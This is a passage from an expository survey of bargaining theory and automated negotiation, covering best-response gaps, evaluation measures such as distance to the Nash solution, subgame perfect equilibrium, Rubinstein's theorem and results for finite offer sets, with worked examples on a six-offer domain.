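| Insist on 7 | 12 (0) | 7 (0) | 2 (2) |
| Insist on 4 | 12 (0) | 4 (3) | 4 (0) |

The gap is well defined in every case, but it depends on the opponent. If the three versions of agent 2 are equally common, insisting on 7 has the smallest average gap, 2/3. If nearly all opponents insist on 8, insisting on 4 is better. If every opponent will take 3, agent 1 gets a perfect score with any of the three strategies, so its score doesn't show which one it uses.

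A more flexible agent 1 could propose B, then C, then D, and reject everything it receives. It would get 12, 7 and 4 against the three opponents, with no gap against any of them. This doesn't show that a clever enough agent could have no gap against every possible opponent.

No strategy is a best response to every opponent, because two opponents can behave identically until agent 1 has made the last proposal. A firm agent 2 insists on 8 throughout, while a bluffing agent 2 insists on 8 until the final round and then accepts anything worth more than 2. If agent 1 proposes B in the final round, it gets 12 from the bluffer but only 2 from the firm opponent. If it proposes D, it gets 4 from either, which is 8 less than it could have got from the bluffer.

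Much of the field has accepted this dependence and designs agents for it. Chang (2020), in *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describes work that focuses less on optimal play than on adaptive agents that exploit their opponents' habits. Chang's neural networks learned to exploit opponents that conceded according to how much time had passed. A high score against such an opponent depends partly on its predictability and may not carry over to a less predictable one.

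### Is there an upper bound?

De Jonge argues that the optimum under full information gives an upper bound for agents that negotiate without it. Whether this is right depends on what the full information covers and how the optimum is defined.

The claim is true if the opponent's strategy is fixed and known. The best response gets the highest score available against that strategy, and an agent that knows less cannot do better on average. In the table above, these upper bounds are 12, 7 and 4. Knowing the opponent's utilities is not enough to compute them, because all three versions of agent 2 have the same utilities and differ only in what they insist on.

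The claim fails if the optimum is a compromise that two rational, fully informed agents are supposed to reach. Suppose that compromise is C, which gives agent 1 a utility of 7. An agent 1 that knows nothing about agent 2's preferences might propose B simply because it likes B, and get 12 because agent 2 accepts a utility of 3. C may still be a sensible benchmark, but an agent can beat it just because its opponent accepts a
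 poor deal.

Some bounds hold more widely. If agent 2 never accepts a deal that leaves it no better off than walking away, agent 1 cannot get more than 12. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of language models that run an online business, uses a similar ceiling. It compares the surplus a model captures with what it would get by closing every honest deal at the supplier's floor price. The buyer cannot exceed this limit as long as suppliers hold to their floors, and it is hard to reach because a supplier that bargains at all well will keep some of the surplus. Two good agents cannot both reach their ceilings, which in the six-offer domain are 12 for agent 1 and 8 for agent 2.

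If an agent negotiates only with copies of itself and takes both roles equally often, its average score is half the average combined utility of the two sides. No offer in the domain has a combined utility above 15, so the agent's average score cannot exceed 7.5.

### Reference points in competitions and benchmarks

In practice, evaluations report several measures. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* lists average individual utility, agreement rate, the sum of both agents' utilities and the distance to a fair solution among ANAC's measures. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig et al., 2020) also includes the distance to the Pareto frontier, which for a finite list of offers is the distance to the nearest Pareto-optimal offer.

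The fair solution is often the Nash bargaining solution, the offer that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their reservation values. In the six-offer domain, this is C, with gains of 5 and 4 and a product of 20. The possible results score as follows on each measure, using straight-line distances on a graph of the two utilities.

| Result | Utilities | Distance to nearest Pareto-optimal offer | Sum of utilities | Distance to Nash solution |
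|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 12, 3 | 0 | 15 | 5.8 |
| C | 7, 6 | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| D | 4, 8 | 0 | 12 | 3.6 |
| E | 5, 5 | 2.2 | 10 | 2.2 |
| No deal | 2, 2 | 6.3 | 4 | 6.4 |

The agreement rate counts B, C, D and E equally, so it does not favour one equilibrium that ends in a deal over another. But it scores any deal above no deal, so an agent 2 that accepts A raises the rate even though it would have been better off walking away. The rate also depends on which negotiations are counted. *E-Commerce Bench* excludes sessions that a model abandons halfway, so it reports the number of those sessions separately.

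Distance to the Pareto frontier is also neutral between B, C and D, and it penalises E for waste. Vente and colleagues point out that computing it requires perfect information. A tournament organiser who wrote both utility functions has that information, but a company reviewing last year's contracts probably does not.

The sum of utilities does rank B above C and C above D, but this ranking depends on the units. Multiplying agent 2's utilities by three doesn't change its preferences, but the sums become 21 for B, 25 for C and 28 for D, which reverses the ranking. Adding utilities makes sense when both are amounts of money, as in the sale of the machine, but there every price gives the same total gain of €200, so the sum doesn't distinguish between prices. *PieArena* (2026), a benchmark for language models, measures joint surplus over what the parties could get elsewhere and scores a failed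 negotiation as zero. In the six-offer domain, that would subtract 4 from every sum and leave the order unchanged.

Scoring a deal by its distance to the Nash solution treats C as correct and marks B and D down for being different, even though all three are equilibrium results. E scores better than B or D because it is closer to C, although E wastes value for both sides and B and D waste none. B has the highest sum in the table but scores only a little better than no deal.

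*Personalized Affective Perception via Continual Learning in Human-Agent Negotiation* (2026) uses this distance as its measure of "joint-outcome optimality", a name that is accurate only if one accepts the Nash solution as the optimum. The paper defines the distance for agreements that the parties reached, so it needs to be reported alongside the agreement rate. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports the deal rate, the sum and both distances for language models acting as buyers and sellers, which lets a reader distinguish waste from a lopsided division.

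Evaluations that use the same Nash solution as a benchmark can still rank results differently. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (2026) divides a method's product by the product at the Nash solution. By that ratio, D scores 60 per cent, B 50 and E 45, so E comes last among the four deals instead of second. The paper reports distance to the frontier as a separate measure, "independent of the Nash objective".

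The treatment of reservation values can also change the Nash solution. Vente and colleagues define it by multiplying the utilities themselves, as does Chang, while ANAC's 2024 rules subtract the reservation values first. Both definitions give C here, but if agent 2's reservation value rose from 2 to 5, the ANAC definition would give D and the other would still give C.

Some researchers report several measures and leave the choice to the reader. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) reports the sum of the players' utilities, the lowest utility among them and the product. On the six-offer list, B scores best on the sum and C on the other two. In its 2024 league, ANAC similarly awarded one category to the agent with the highest average utility and another to the agent with the smallest average distance to the Nash solution, a measure meant "to emphasize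 the cooperative challenge that the negotiation agents face". An agent 1 that usually obtained B would do well in the utility category and badly in the other.

Average individual utility can be computed without choosing an equilibrium, but like the best-response gap, it depends on which other agents enter. It also needs a common scale, as Vente and colleagues note, because an agent could otherwise raise its score just by expressing its utilities in bigger numbers.

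ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) puts scores on a common scale by dividing an agent's gain over its reservation value by the largest gain it could have made. For agent 1, B is then worth 10/12, or 0.83, and C 0.42. The 2026 score also includes an extra point, which the two agents share according to how well each misled the other about its preferences, but it has no term for distance to a fair solution. ANAC's *HAN* (2026) lists winners for individual advantage and for subjective evaluation in a separate league where programs negotiate with people.

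*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) bases its efficiency benchmark on Rubinstein's result that alternating offers have a unique equilibrium when delay is costly and agents make only threats they would carry out. The benchmark gives an evaluator a single target if the negotiation meets those conditions, but a negotiation with a finite list of offers, a deadline and no cost of delay does not meet them.

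## The view that only credible refusals count

Most of the equilibria in the six-offer domain depend on refusals that the agents would not want to carry out. In the equilibrium that ends in C, agent 2's threshold of 6 commits it to refusing B. Suppose agent 1 makes the last proposal and proposes B anyway. If agent 2 cares only about its own utility, it will accept B, which gives it 3, because no deal gives it only 2. If agent 1 foresees this, it has no reason to concede.

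A planned refusal is a non-credible threat if the agent would not want to carry it out when the time came. Nash equilibrium allows such threats because a bad plan does not lower an agent's payoff if the agent never has to carry it out. In 1965 the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the two strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point of the game onward, including points that play never reaches. The moment after agent 1 proposes B in the last round is one of those points. Agent 2's only best response there is to accept, so its threshold of 6 violates this condition.

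In their survey of bargaining models, Binmore and colleagues treat this as a question of commitment. If players could bind themselves to hold out for particular shares, any division could still result. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, they doubt that bargainers can do so. A player may call an offer final, but the other can dismiss this as "mere bombast" unless the first player would actually want to act on it.

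This doubt is weaker for software. A firm can install a program that refuses everything below 6 and leave it unchanged until the deadline. The program will then refuse B however much the firm loses as a result. But the commitment helps only if the other side knows about it in time to give way, and agents that can exchange only offers cannot prove how their code works.

### Working backwards from the deadline

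When the number of rounds is fixed, we can find the subgame perfect equilibria by backward induction, the method Ståhl used. We work out what a rational agent would do at the last decision in the game, then use the answer to settle the decision before it. In the six-offer domain with a limit of three rounds, agent 1 makes the last proposal.

1. In round 3, agent 2 will accept anything worth more than 2, which means any offer except A. Agent 1 likes B best of these. If the negotiation gets this far, it ends in B.

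2. In round 2, agent 1 can get 12 by waiting, so it will refuse C, D, E and F. It would accept A, but A is worth only 1 to agent 2. The most agent 2 can get is 3, either by proposing B itself or by letting agent 1 propose it in the next round.

3. In round 1, agent 2 expects 3 if it refuses. Agent 1 could get it to accept C, D, E or F, but agent 1 likes all of these less than B. It can propose B immediately or wait until round 3.

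The result is B for this limit and every other odd limit, because adding two rounds only repeats the second and third steps. With an even limit, agent 2 makes the last proposal. Agent 1 will then accept anything except F, and agent 2 likes D best of what remains. By the same backward reasoning, the agents agree on D in the first round.

| Last proposer | Offers the other agent would accept in the last round | Result | Utilities |
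|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | B, C, D, E, F | B | 12, 3 |
| Agent 2 | A, B, C, D, E | D | 4, 8 |

Neither limit leads to C, the compromise between them. Subgame perfection also rules out E and the breakdown of negotiations, because both require an agent to refuse a deal in the last round that is worth more to it than walking away. This leaves one result for any given number of rounds, compared with five under Nash equilibrium.

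Subgame perfection allows some stubborn strategies. If agent 1 makes the last proposal, its threshold of 12 is credible because it can expect to get B at the end. The threshold strategies for B form a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever the limit is odd and at least three. The threat is not credible if it comes from the agent that has to respond to the last proposal.

The result also holds for any finite domain with at least one individually rational offer, provided that neither agent is indifferent between any two outcomes. The negotiation then ends in the last proposer's favourite among the individually rational offers. The last proposer will not accept a worse offer in an earlier round, and the other agent will not propose anything the last proposer likes more, since every such offer is worse for the other agent than no deal.

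### The last proposer's advantage

The main objection to this view is that the result depends on who proposes last. Going from 100 rounds to 101 changes the result from D to B, which triples agent 1's utility and cuts agent 2's from 8 to 3. In the sale of the machine, the price would be €499 if the seller proposes last and €301 if the buyer does. One more round, which the parties might never use, moves €198 of a €200 gain from one side to the other, although their needs and alternatives stay the same. When the deadline is a limit on clock time, the agents do not know who will propose last.

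Defenders have a fair reply to part of this. The rules of the game give the last proposer enormous power, and a theory that left this out would be wrong about the game. If the prediction looks absurd for an actual negotiation, it is more likely that the rules describe that negotiation badly than that the theory is wrong.

The rules don't penalize delay. Binmore and colleagues cite the economist John Cross, who remarked that if the date of an agreement did not matter, it would not matter whether the parties agreed at all. In the six-offer domain, the parties lose nothing by waiting until the last round, when everything is at stake. If each round of delay reduced their payoffs, they would lose something with every refusal, and the last round might lose its special importance.

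### A pie that shrinks every round

Economists usually model this cost with a discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of a deal for each round of delay. Suppose two players divide a pie of size 1 and get nothing if they fail to agree. With d = 0.9, half the pie is worth 0.5 in the first round, 0.45 in the second and 0.405 in the third.

Let x(N) be the share that the first proposer gets when there are N rounds. With one round, the responder can only accept or get nothing, so the first proposer takes everything and x(1) = 1. With N rounds, a responder who refuses becomes the first proposer in a game with N − 1 rounds. That is worth d × x(N − 1) to it now, so the first proposer has to offer exactly this much and keeps the rest:

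x(N) = 1 − d × x(N − 1).

Applying this rule repeatedly gives

x(N) = 1 − d + d² − d³ + … + (−d)^(N−1) = (1 − (−d)^N)/(1 + d).

*Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2006) starts from the same alternating sum in its work on negotiating programs. In equilibrium, the first proposer offers this division and the other player accepts it immediately. For d = 0.9, the shares are as follows.

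| Rounds | First proposer's share |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.34 |
| 11 | 0.69 |
| No limit | 0.526 |

With few rounds, the last proposer still takes most of the pie. As the number of rounds N grows, the first proposer's share approaches 1/(1 + d), whether N is odd or even. The share differs from this value by d^N/(1 + d), so it takes 38 rounds to bring the difference below 0.01 when d = 0.9, and 390 rounds when d = 0.99. When d = 1, the share keeps alternating between 1 and 0 as N grows, so the objection applies in full.

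### Rubinstein's unique division

Without a deadline, there is no last round to work backwards from. Rubinstein showed that only one division is still possible when refusals must be credible. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, explains why the other Nash equilibria fail this requirement. Suppose that both players plan to insist on half the pie forever, and d = 0.9. A player who refuses an offer expects to get half in the next round, worth 0.45 now. If the other player offers 0.46, the plan requires a refusal, but accepting is better.

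Rubinstein's theorem allows the players to differ in patience. If their discount factors are d₁ and d₂, and player 1 proposes first, every subgame perfect equilibrium gives player 1 the share

(1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂)

and player 2 the rest, in the first round. Rubinstein's own proof is difficult, as Rasmusen (2001) remarks in his reading notes, which point to an easier one by Avner Shaked and John Sutton. Their idea is to put bounds on what each player could get in any equilibrium, without first finding the strategies.

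Let m₁ and M₁ be the least and the most that player 1 can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium when it proposes first. Let m₂ and M₂ be the same quantities for player 2 when player 2 proposes first.

1. Suppose player 1 proposes first. If player 2 refuses, it becomes the first proposer in the game that follows and gets at most M₂, which is worth d₂M₂ now. Player 2 must therefore accept anything above d₂M₂, so m₁ ≥ 1 − d₂M₂.

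2. Suppose player 2 proposes first. Player 1 can refuse and get at least m₁ one round later, which is worth d₁m₁ now. It will not settle for less, so M₂ ≤ 1 − d₁m₁.

3. Putting the second inequality into the first gives m₁ ≥ 1 − d₂(1 − d₁m₁), and therefore m₁ ≥ (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

4. Swapping the players in the first two steps gives m₂ ≥ 1 − d₁M₁ and M₁ ≤ 1 − d₂m₂. Together these yield M₁ ≤ (1 − d₂)/(1 − d₁d₂).

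In every subgame perfect equilibrium, player 1 gets at least this share and at most this share, so it gets exactly this share.

Such an equilibrium exists. If both players have the discount factor d, each can always ask for 1/(1 + d) and accept any share of at least d/(1 + d). A player who refuses d/(1 + d) will get 1/(1 + d) a round later, which is worth d/(1 + d) now, so refusing brings no gain. With d = 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.526 and the other player 0.474. The games with deadlines approach these same shares, and Binmore and colleagues describe a general reason for this in their survey. When the value of every possible deal shrinks over time and the game without a deadline has a unique equilibrium result, the results of the games with deadlines converge to it as the deadline gets longer. A deadline far enough in the future therefore hardly changes how the players split a divisible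 pie.

The split now depends on patience rather than on who makes the last proposal. If player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and player 2 has one of 0.8, player 1 gets 0.71 of the pie. If the factors are swapped, player 1 gets 0.36. Patience seems a more sensible basis for a prediction than whether the number of rounds is odd, since a party that urgently needs a deal is in a weaker position in most negotiations.

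But the prediction depends on how delay costs the players. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed amount for each round instead of losing a percentage of the pie. If player 1 proposes first and pays 0.01 a round while player 2 pays 0.02, player 1 gets the whole pie. With the costs reversed, player 1 gets only 0.01. A small difference in costs therefore decides almost the entire split, much as making the last proposal did.

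### How Nash's solution reappears

With equal discount factors, the first proposer's share 1/(1 + d) approaches one half as d approaches 1. An equal split is also the Nash bargaining solution for this pie, because it maximises the product of the two shares. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved that the connection is general. They studied two versions of the alternating-offers game, one where players have a reason to settle because they are impatient and one where they have a reason to settle because the negotiation might collapse. Each version has a unique subgame perfect result, which approaches a Nash bargaining solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, for instance because the delay between offers becomes very short.

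For example, suppose that each refusal carries a 10 per cent risk of collapse, which would leave both players with nothing. Player 1's utility equals its share of the pie, and player 2's is the square root of its share, which makes player 2 more risk-averse. In equilibrium, each proposer offers just enough to make the other indifferent between accepting and refusing. Player 1 gets 0.701 of the pie when it proposes and 0.631 when player 2 proposes.

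Moving from player 1's proposal to player 2's multiplies player 1's utility by 0.9 and divides player 2's by 0.9, so the product of their utilities is 0.383 under both. With a 1 per cent risk, player 1 gets 0.670 under its own proposal and 0.663 under player 2's. As the risk approaches zero, both proposals approach the division with the largest product, which lies between them and gives player 1 two thirds.

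So a formula that Nash had justified by general principles also follows from a game in which each side acts in its own interest. But the 1986 result holds only if the bargaining solution uses the right utilities and "the proper disagreement point", meaning the pair of utilities from which to measure the players' gains. That pair is not always what the players would get by walking away.

The survey by Binmore and colleagues illustrates the difference with a game in which two impatient players with d = 0.9 divide a pie, and either can quit after refusing an offer and take an alternative elsewhere. Suppose player 2's alternative is worth 0.4 and player 1 has none. Player 2 can expect 0.474 by staying, so a threat to leave is not credible, and the alternative changes nothing. Yet a Nash bargaining solution that used 0.4 as player 2's reservation value would give 0.7 of the pie to player 2. If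 the alternative were worth 0.6, player 2 would get 0.6 and player 1 would get 0.4. Someone who scores a negotiating program by its distance to the Nash solution therefore needs to know whether a reservation value is what an agent gets if time runs out or what it could get by leaving early, because the two can have quite different effects on a rational negotiation.

### Discounting on a short list

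The pie results rely on the players being able to divide the pie in any proportion. When refusing becomes slightly worse for the responder, the proposer can then ask for slightly more. If there are only six possible offers, there may not be one that is just slightly better for the proposer.

Suppose that in the six-offer domain each round of delay multiplies both agents' gains over their reservation values by d. Without delay, agents 1 and 2 gain 10 and 1 from B, 5 and 4 from C, and 2 and 6 from D. With two rounds and d = 0.9, agent 2 can wait for D and gain 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. Agent 2 therefore refuses C, which would give it only 4 in the first round, and agent 1 has to open with D. Discounting makes the agents settle immediately, but on the same deal as before. The next table gives the result for other discount factors.

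| Discount factor | Odd limit of three or more rounds | Even limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | B | D |
| 0.9 | B | D |
| 0.6 | B | C |
| 0.45 | C | C |

At 0.9, a longer deadline makes no difference. B is still the result with 1,001 rounds and D with 1,000, because the gaps between the offers do not shrink. For C to be the result whether the limit is odd or even, each round of delay must destroy at least half of the remaining gain, which is hard to imagine for two programs that exchange offers every few milliseconds.

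The defenders' second reply is therefore convincing for large sums of money but much weaker for short lists of contracts. Even with money, Rubinstein's uniqueness result can fail if the players are patient enough, because currency has a smallest unit.

### Equilibria that programs can compute

Computer scientists took up this theory because it gives a program something to calculate. Most contracts have several issues, such as price, delivery and quality, and Fatima and colleagues worked out how two fully informed agents would negotiate them all at once. In their basic model, each issue is a pie of size 1. The agents attach different weights to the pies, all the pies shrink with each round, and every proposal divides all of them.

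The last proposer would take everything. In any earlier round, the proposer has to give the other agent exactly what that agent could expect by refusing, and it wants to lose as little of its own utility as possible. So it first gives away the issue on which it loses the least utility for each unit the other agent gains, then the issue with the next-smallest loss per unit, and stops as soon as the other agent has enough.

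In one of their examples, there are two issues, two rounds and a discount factor of 0.5. Agent *a* values the first issue at 1 and the second at 2, and agent *b* has the opposite weights. If *a* proposes first, it knows that *b* could reject the offer and take all of both issues in the second round, when they would be worth 1.5 to *b* after discounting. Agent *a* therefore offers *b* three quarters of the first issue, which *b* values more, and keeps everything else. Agent *a* gets a utility of 2.25 and *b* gets 1.5. If *b* proposes first, the utilities are swapped.

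The calculation grows only in proportion to the number of issues times the number of rounds, so a program can find this equilibrium quickly even for a large contract. The result is also Pareto-optimal, but only because the agents negotiate the issues as a package. In an example with three issues, the package gives *a* 5.125 and *b* 0.875. If the agents settle the third issue separately from the other two, *b* still gets 0.875 while *a* gets only 3.75. The agents make no empty threats in either case, but they waste value in the second because they cannot trade a concession on one issue for one on another.

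In *Multi-player Multi-issue Negotiation with Complete Information*, Wu, de Weerdt and colleagues extended this kind of calculation to more than two players, each of whom bids only for its own share. In their example, three students want to share an office and its cupboard. If they have not agreed by the end of the third round, the dean will give the room to someone else. Whoever bids first in that round could take 70 per cent of both the office time and the cupboard, leaving the others barely better off than with nothing. Working back from that round gives a first-round deal that each student slightly prefers to waiting. Wu and colleagues offer their model as a benchmark and as a step towards the harder case in which players do not know one another's preferences.

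### What ties do to the prediction

Backward induction gives a single answer as long as no agent faces a choice between two equally good actions. Fatima and colleagues state that, in their model, the equilibrium deal for a given first proposer is unique if no two issues have the same ratio of *a*'s weight to *b*'s weight. When two issues have the same ratio, the proposer can give away either one first. In their example of such a tie, both ways of dividing the issues give *a* 1.5 and *b* 3, so both agents are indifferent between the two contracts.

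Ties can cause a bigger problem when the list of possible deals is finite, because requiring refusals to be credible may not rule out dominated offers. In Nash's barter between Bill and Jack, suppose Bill makes the last proposal. He gets 28 if he gives Jack the book and two of the whip, bat and hat, which leaves Jack with 8. He also gets 28 if he swaps one of those two for the ball, but then Jack has only 7. Bill is indifferent, so both deals are subgame perfect results, even though the second is worse for Jack and no better for Bill.

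Jack may face a tie as well. If Bill offers him only the book and the whip, Jack has 6, the same as he would have without a deal. Accepting and refusing are therefore equally good for him, and both are credible. Bill gets 30 if Jack would accept this offer but has to settle for 28 if Jack would refuse it, and the theory does not determine which Jack would do.

When the players can divide a pie anywhere, the second kind of tie is harmless, because the proposer can offer slightly more to make acceptance strictly better for the responder. Fatima and colleagues mention this adjustment but assume for simplicity that the responder accepts an offer of nothing. Bill can't make such a small concession, and he has to give up at least 2 to break the tie.

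Wu and colleagues deal with the first kind of tie by assuming "benevolence", which means that a player who is indifferent between several results chooses the one that is best for the others. The result is then Pareto-optimal, and Bill would leave Jack with 8 instead of 7. The assumption is mild, since a player helps only when they lose nothing by helping, but it does not follow from self-interest. A program's designers have to add it deliberately, and they can't be sure that its opponent's designers have done the same.

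### When a rejected offer cannot return

A change in the rules can weaken the last proposer without discounting. Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018), in *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, analysed a protocol in which the agents take turns as usual but no offer may be made twice. With six possible offers, the negotiation lasts at most six rounds, and the agents accept the last remaining offer because, in this model, they prefer any deal to none. The agents need only rank the offers, without ties, and do not have to assign them numerical values.

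Refusing an offer in this protocol removes it permanently, so a refusal works as a veto. Suppose the reservation values in the six-offer domain are 0 instead of 2, so that both agents prefer every offer to no deal. Under the ordinary protocol, the last proposer would then get its favourite offer, A or F. If agents cannot repeat offers, the equilibrium strategies of Erlich and colleagues lead to the following negotiation.

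| Round | Proposal | Offers left after refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent 1 proposes A | B, C, D, E, F |
| 2 | Agent 2 proposes F | B, C, D, E |
| 3 | Agent 1 proposes B | C, D, E |
| 4 | Agent 2 proposes D | C, E |
| 5 | Agent 1 proposes E | C |
| 6 | Agent 2 proposes C | agreement |

Each agent keeps proposing the remaining offer that the other likes least, and the other refuses it. Every refusal is credible because the refusing agent expects C, which it prefers to the offer. The result would also be C if agent 2 started.

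The result follows from the number of offers each agent can refuse. With six offers, agent 1, who proposes first, can refuse two before the final round, and agent 2 can refuse three. Agent 2 can therefore avoid its three worst offers, A, B and E, and agent 1 can avoid its two worst, F and D, which leaves only C. Nejat Anbarci, who introduced the protocol, had shown that the protocol's subgame perfect result is always unique and Pareto-optimal. Erlich and colleagues found strategies that a program can compute in time proportional to the number of offers.

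The order of play can still matter. The first worked example has six outcomes, numbered 1 to 6. The first proposer ranks them 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and the other party ranks them 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. The result is outcome 3, the first proposer's fourth choice and the other party's second. If the other party started instead, the same counting would lead to outcome 6, its own fourth choice and the first party's favourite. With an even number of offers, the agent that responds first has one more veto, which helps it here. The effect is smaller than under the ordinary protocol, though, because neither agent can force an outcome in the bottom half of the other's ranking unless it has the extra veto, and even then only by one place.

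Hazon, Erlich and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiation strategies for agents with ordinal preferences*, later tested a program that follows these strategies on human negotiators. Two firms using such programs would first have to agree on the rules. A firm that knows it will make the last proposal under the ordinary protocol can expect to do better under that protocol, so it has no selfish reason to agree to a ban on repeated offers.

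## The view that credible refusals still leave many agreements

Rubinstein's theorem gives a single division of the pie only because the players can cut it as finely as they like. Suppose two players have 100 cents to share and cannot split a cent. They take turns making offers, with no final round, and have the same discount factor. Van Damme, Selten and Winter (1989) proved in *Alternating Bid Bargaining with a Smallest Money Unit* that every division is a subgame perfect outcome if the players are patient enough. The result shows a limit of the credibility condition, which Selten himself had introduced.

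### When a cent is too much to concede

Take any division, and let s be one player's share in cents. Both players always propose this division, and each accepts only offers that give it at least its own share. A player who refuses an offer makes the next proposal and gets s a round later, which is worth d × s now. The best offer it ever has to refuse gives it s − 1. Refusing is therefore credible if d × s ≥ s − 1, or

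(1 − d) × s ≤ 1.

The left-hand side is the cost of waiting one round, so a refusal is credible as long as that cost is at most one cent. With d = 0.99, even a player who claims the whole dollar loses only one cent by waiting, so all 101 divisions, from 100–0 to 0–100, are subgame perfect outcomes.

In Rubinstein's game, a proposer could upset a planned even split by offering 49.8 cents, which the other player would accept because waiting for 50 is worth only 49.5. When the smallest coin is a cent, the highest offer below 50 is 49, and the other player does better to wait.

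Van Damme and colleagues calculated how large a sum this argument covers, assuming risk-neutral players, an annual interest rate of 10 per cent and a smallest unit of one cent.

| Time between offers | Largest sum for which every division is an equilibrium outcome |
|---|---|
| One day | $36.50 |
| One hour | $876 |
| One minute | about $52,600 |
| One second | over $3 million |

Interest on $50,000 is just under a cent a minute, so two people who exchange one offer a minute could agree on any division of the money. If programs exchange an offer every millisecond, the same is true of sums up to about $3 billion.

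Muthoo (1991) proved a similar result in *A Note on Bargaining over a Finite Number of Feasible Agreements*. If the list of possible agreements is finite and the rounds are short enough, any Pareto-optimal agreement can be a subgame perfect outcome of Rubinstein's game. In the six-offer domain, this applies to B, C and D, since either agent can still walk away from A or F. Suppose there is no deadline and each round of delay multiplies both agents' gains over their reservation values by 0.9. The next table gives the hardest refusal to justify when both agents always propose the target and accept nothing worse.

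| Target | Hardest refusal | Gain from accepting | Gain from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Agent 1 refuses C | 5 | 9 |
| C | Agent 2 refuses E | 3 | 3.6 |
| D | Agent 2 refuses C | 4 | 5.4 |

Every refusal is credible, so all three eligible offers are equilibrium outcomes again.

Even the dominated offer E can be agreed on when refusals must be credible. In one such equilibrium, agent 1 opens with E, and the agents punish whoever departs from the plan. If agent 1 opens with C instead, they switch to the equilibrium that ends in D. Agent 2 then refuses C because it would gain 4 from C but 5.4 from D in the next round, and agent 1 gains 1.8 instead of the 3 it would have had from E. If agent 2 refuses E, they switch to the equilibrium that ends in B, which is worth only 0.9 to agent 2 after the delay. Agent 1 therefore offers E and agent 2 accepts it. Both threats are credible because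 each one is to switch to an equilibrium.

Van Damme and colleagues used the same kind of punishment to prove that patient players can agree in any round on almost any division of the money, including divisions that leave some of it unclaimed. The only outcomes they ruled out were never agreeing and agreeing that both get nothing. *A note on multi-issue bargaining with a finite set of alternatives* (2006) reports a similarly large set of equilibria for contracts with several issues, including equilibria with arbitrarily long delays.

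### Small coins and short delays

A defender of Rubinstein can reply that a cent hardly matters when the sum is large. If g is the smallest unit, the best and worst equilibrium results for the first proposer differ by at most

g / (1 − d).

With 100 cents and d = 0.9, this limit is 10 cents. Working through the possible offers shows that the first proposer gets between 50 and 55 cents, and Rubinstein's formula gives 52.6. With one offer a day and 10 per cent interest, the limit is $36.50, a trivial part of $50,000.

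The formula also shows why two reasonable ways of idealising the game lead to opposite conclusions. If the unit g shrinks while d stays fixed, the limit goes to zero and only Rubinstein's division remains. If the delay between offers shrinks while g stays fixed, d approaches 1 and the limit soon exceeds the whole sum. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the unit is small compared with the loss from waiting one more round.

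Van Damme and colleagues called Rubinstein's model "an imbalanced idealization" because it includes one tiny influence, a minute's interest, but omits another that works against it. They doubted that either affects real bargainers. They also noted that risk aversion narrows the range of equilibria, so the risk-neutral figures above are the most favourable to their case.

*On the Non-Cooperative Foundations of Cooperative Bargaining* applies the same objection to the link between Rubinstein's game and Nash's solution, which depends on letting discounting vanish. The paper shows that when discounting has almost no effect, any individually rational pair of payoffs can be a subgame perfect outcome. It argues that an analyst would need too much information to identify the correct one.

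A last round that both players know about rules out nearly all of these agreements. In the 100-cent example with d = 0.99, the last proposer can get at least 99 cents in the final round, because the other player will accept one cent. In the round before, waiting for those 99 cents is worth 98.01 cents, so the last proposer refuses an offer of 98. The other player therefore can't expect more than one cent, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Who gets the last cent may still be uncertain.

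This is a good reply for anyone who only wants a definite prediction, but the prediction is odd. With a thousand rounds, the last proposer gets at least 99 cents, while with no limit on rounds the same player could get anything from 0 to 100 cents. A distant deadline gives almost the same result as no deadline when the pie is perfectly divisible, but if the pie is divided in coins and the players are patient, the deadline matters however far away it is.

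### Other changes to the rules

Even when the players know which round is last, many agreements remain possible if they make their proposals simultaneously. Dekel (1990), in *Simultaneous Offers and the Inefficiency of Bargaining*, analysed a two-round game of this kind. If the demands are compatible, each player gets what it asked for. If not, the players try once more to divide a smaller pie. Backward induction needs a player who responds to a proposal already made, and this game has no such player. If player 1 expects player 2 to demand 70 cents in the last round, its best demand is 30, and if it expects 30, its best demand is 70. Almost any other split works too, so the game has very many subgame perfect equilibria.

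Dekel tried a stricter condition called forward induction, under which players treat an unexpected move as evidence of what the other player plans to do next. Suppose d = 0.8 and both players expect an even split in the first round. If player 1 unexpectedly demands more and the round ends without agreement, it must be hoping for over 62.5 cents in the second round, because 62.5 cents then is worth 50 now. Player 2 concludes that player 1 will hold out and gives in, which makes the demand profitable and rules out the even split.

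A first-round agreement that wastes nothing survives this test only if each player's share of the pie is larger than that player's discount factor. With d = 0.4 for both, shares between 40 and 60 cents survive. Once d reaches 0.5, no efficient first-round agreement survives, and only wasteful outcomes remain. With three rounds, an efficient agreement can survive even between patient players, because a first-round refusal might signal a tough demand in either of the next two. A defender of credible refusals can fairly say that simultaneous demands make a different game, but Dekel's result shows that a stricter condition does not always lead to a sensible compromise.

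What the players do while they disagree can also create many equilibria. A firm and a union, for example, can work under the old contract or have a strike. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) studies players who divide a steady stream of income, with no deadline, and play a separate game after each rejection. In one example, this game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by acting selfishly whatever the other does. If both are selfish, each gets 0 for that round. If player 1 cooperates and player 2 does not, player 1 loses 0.2 and player 2 gains 0.6.

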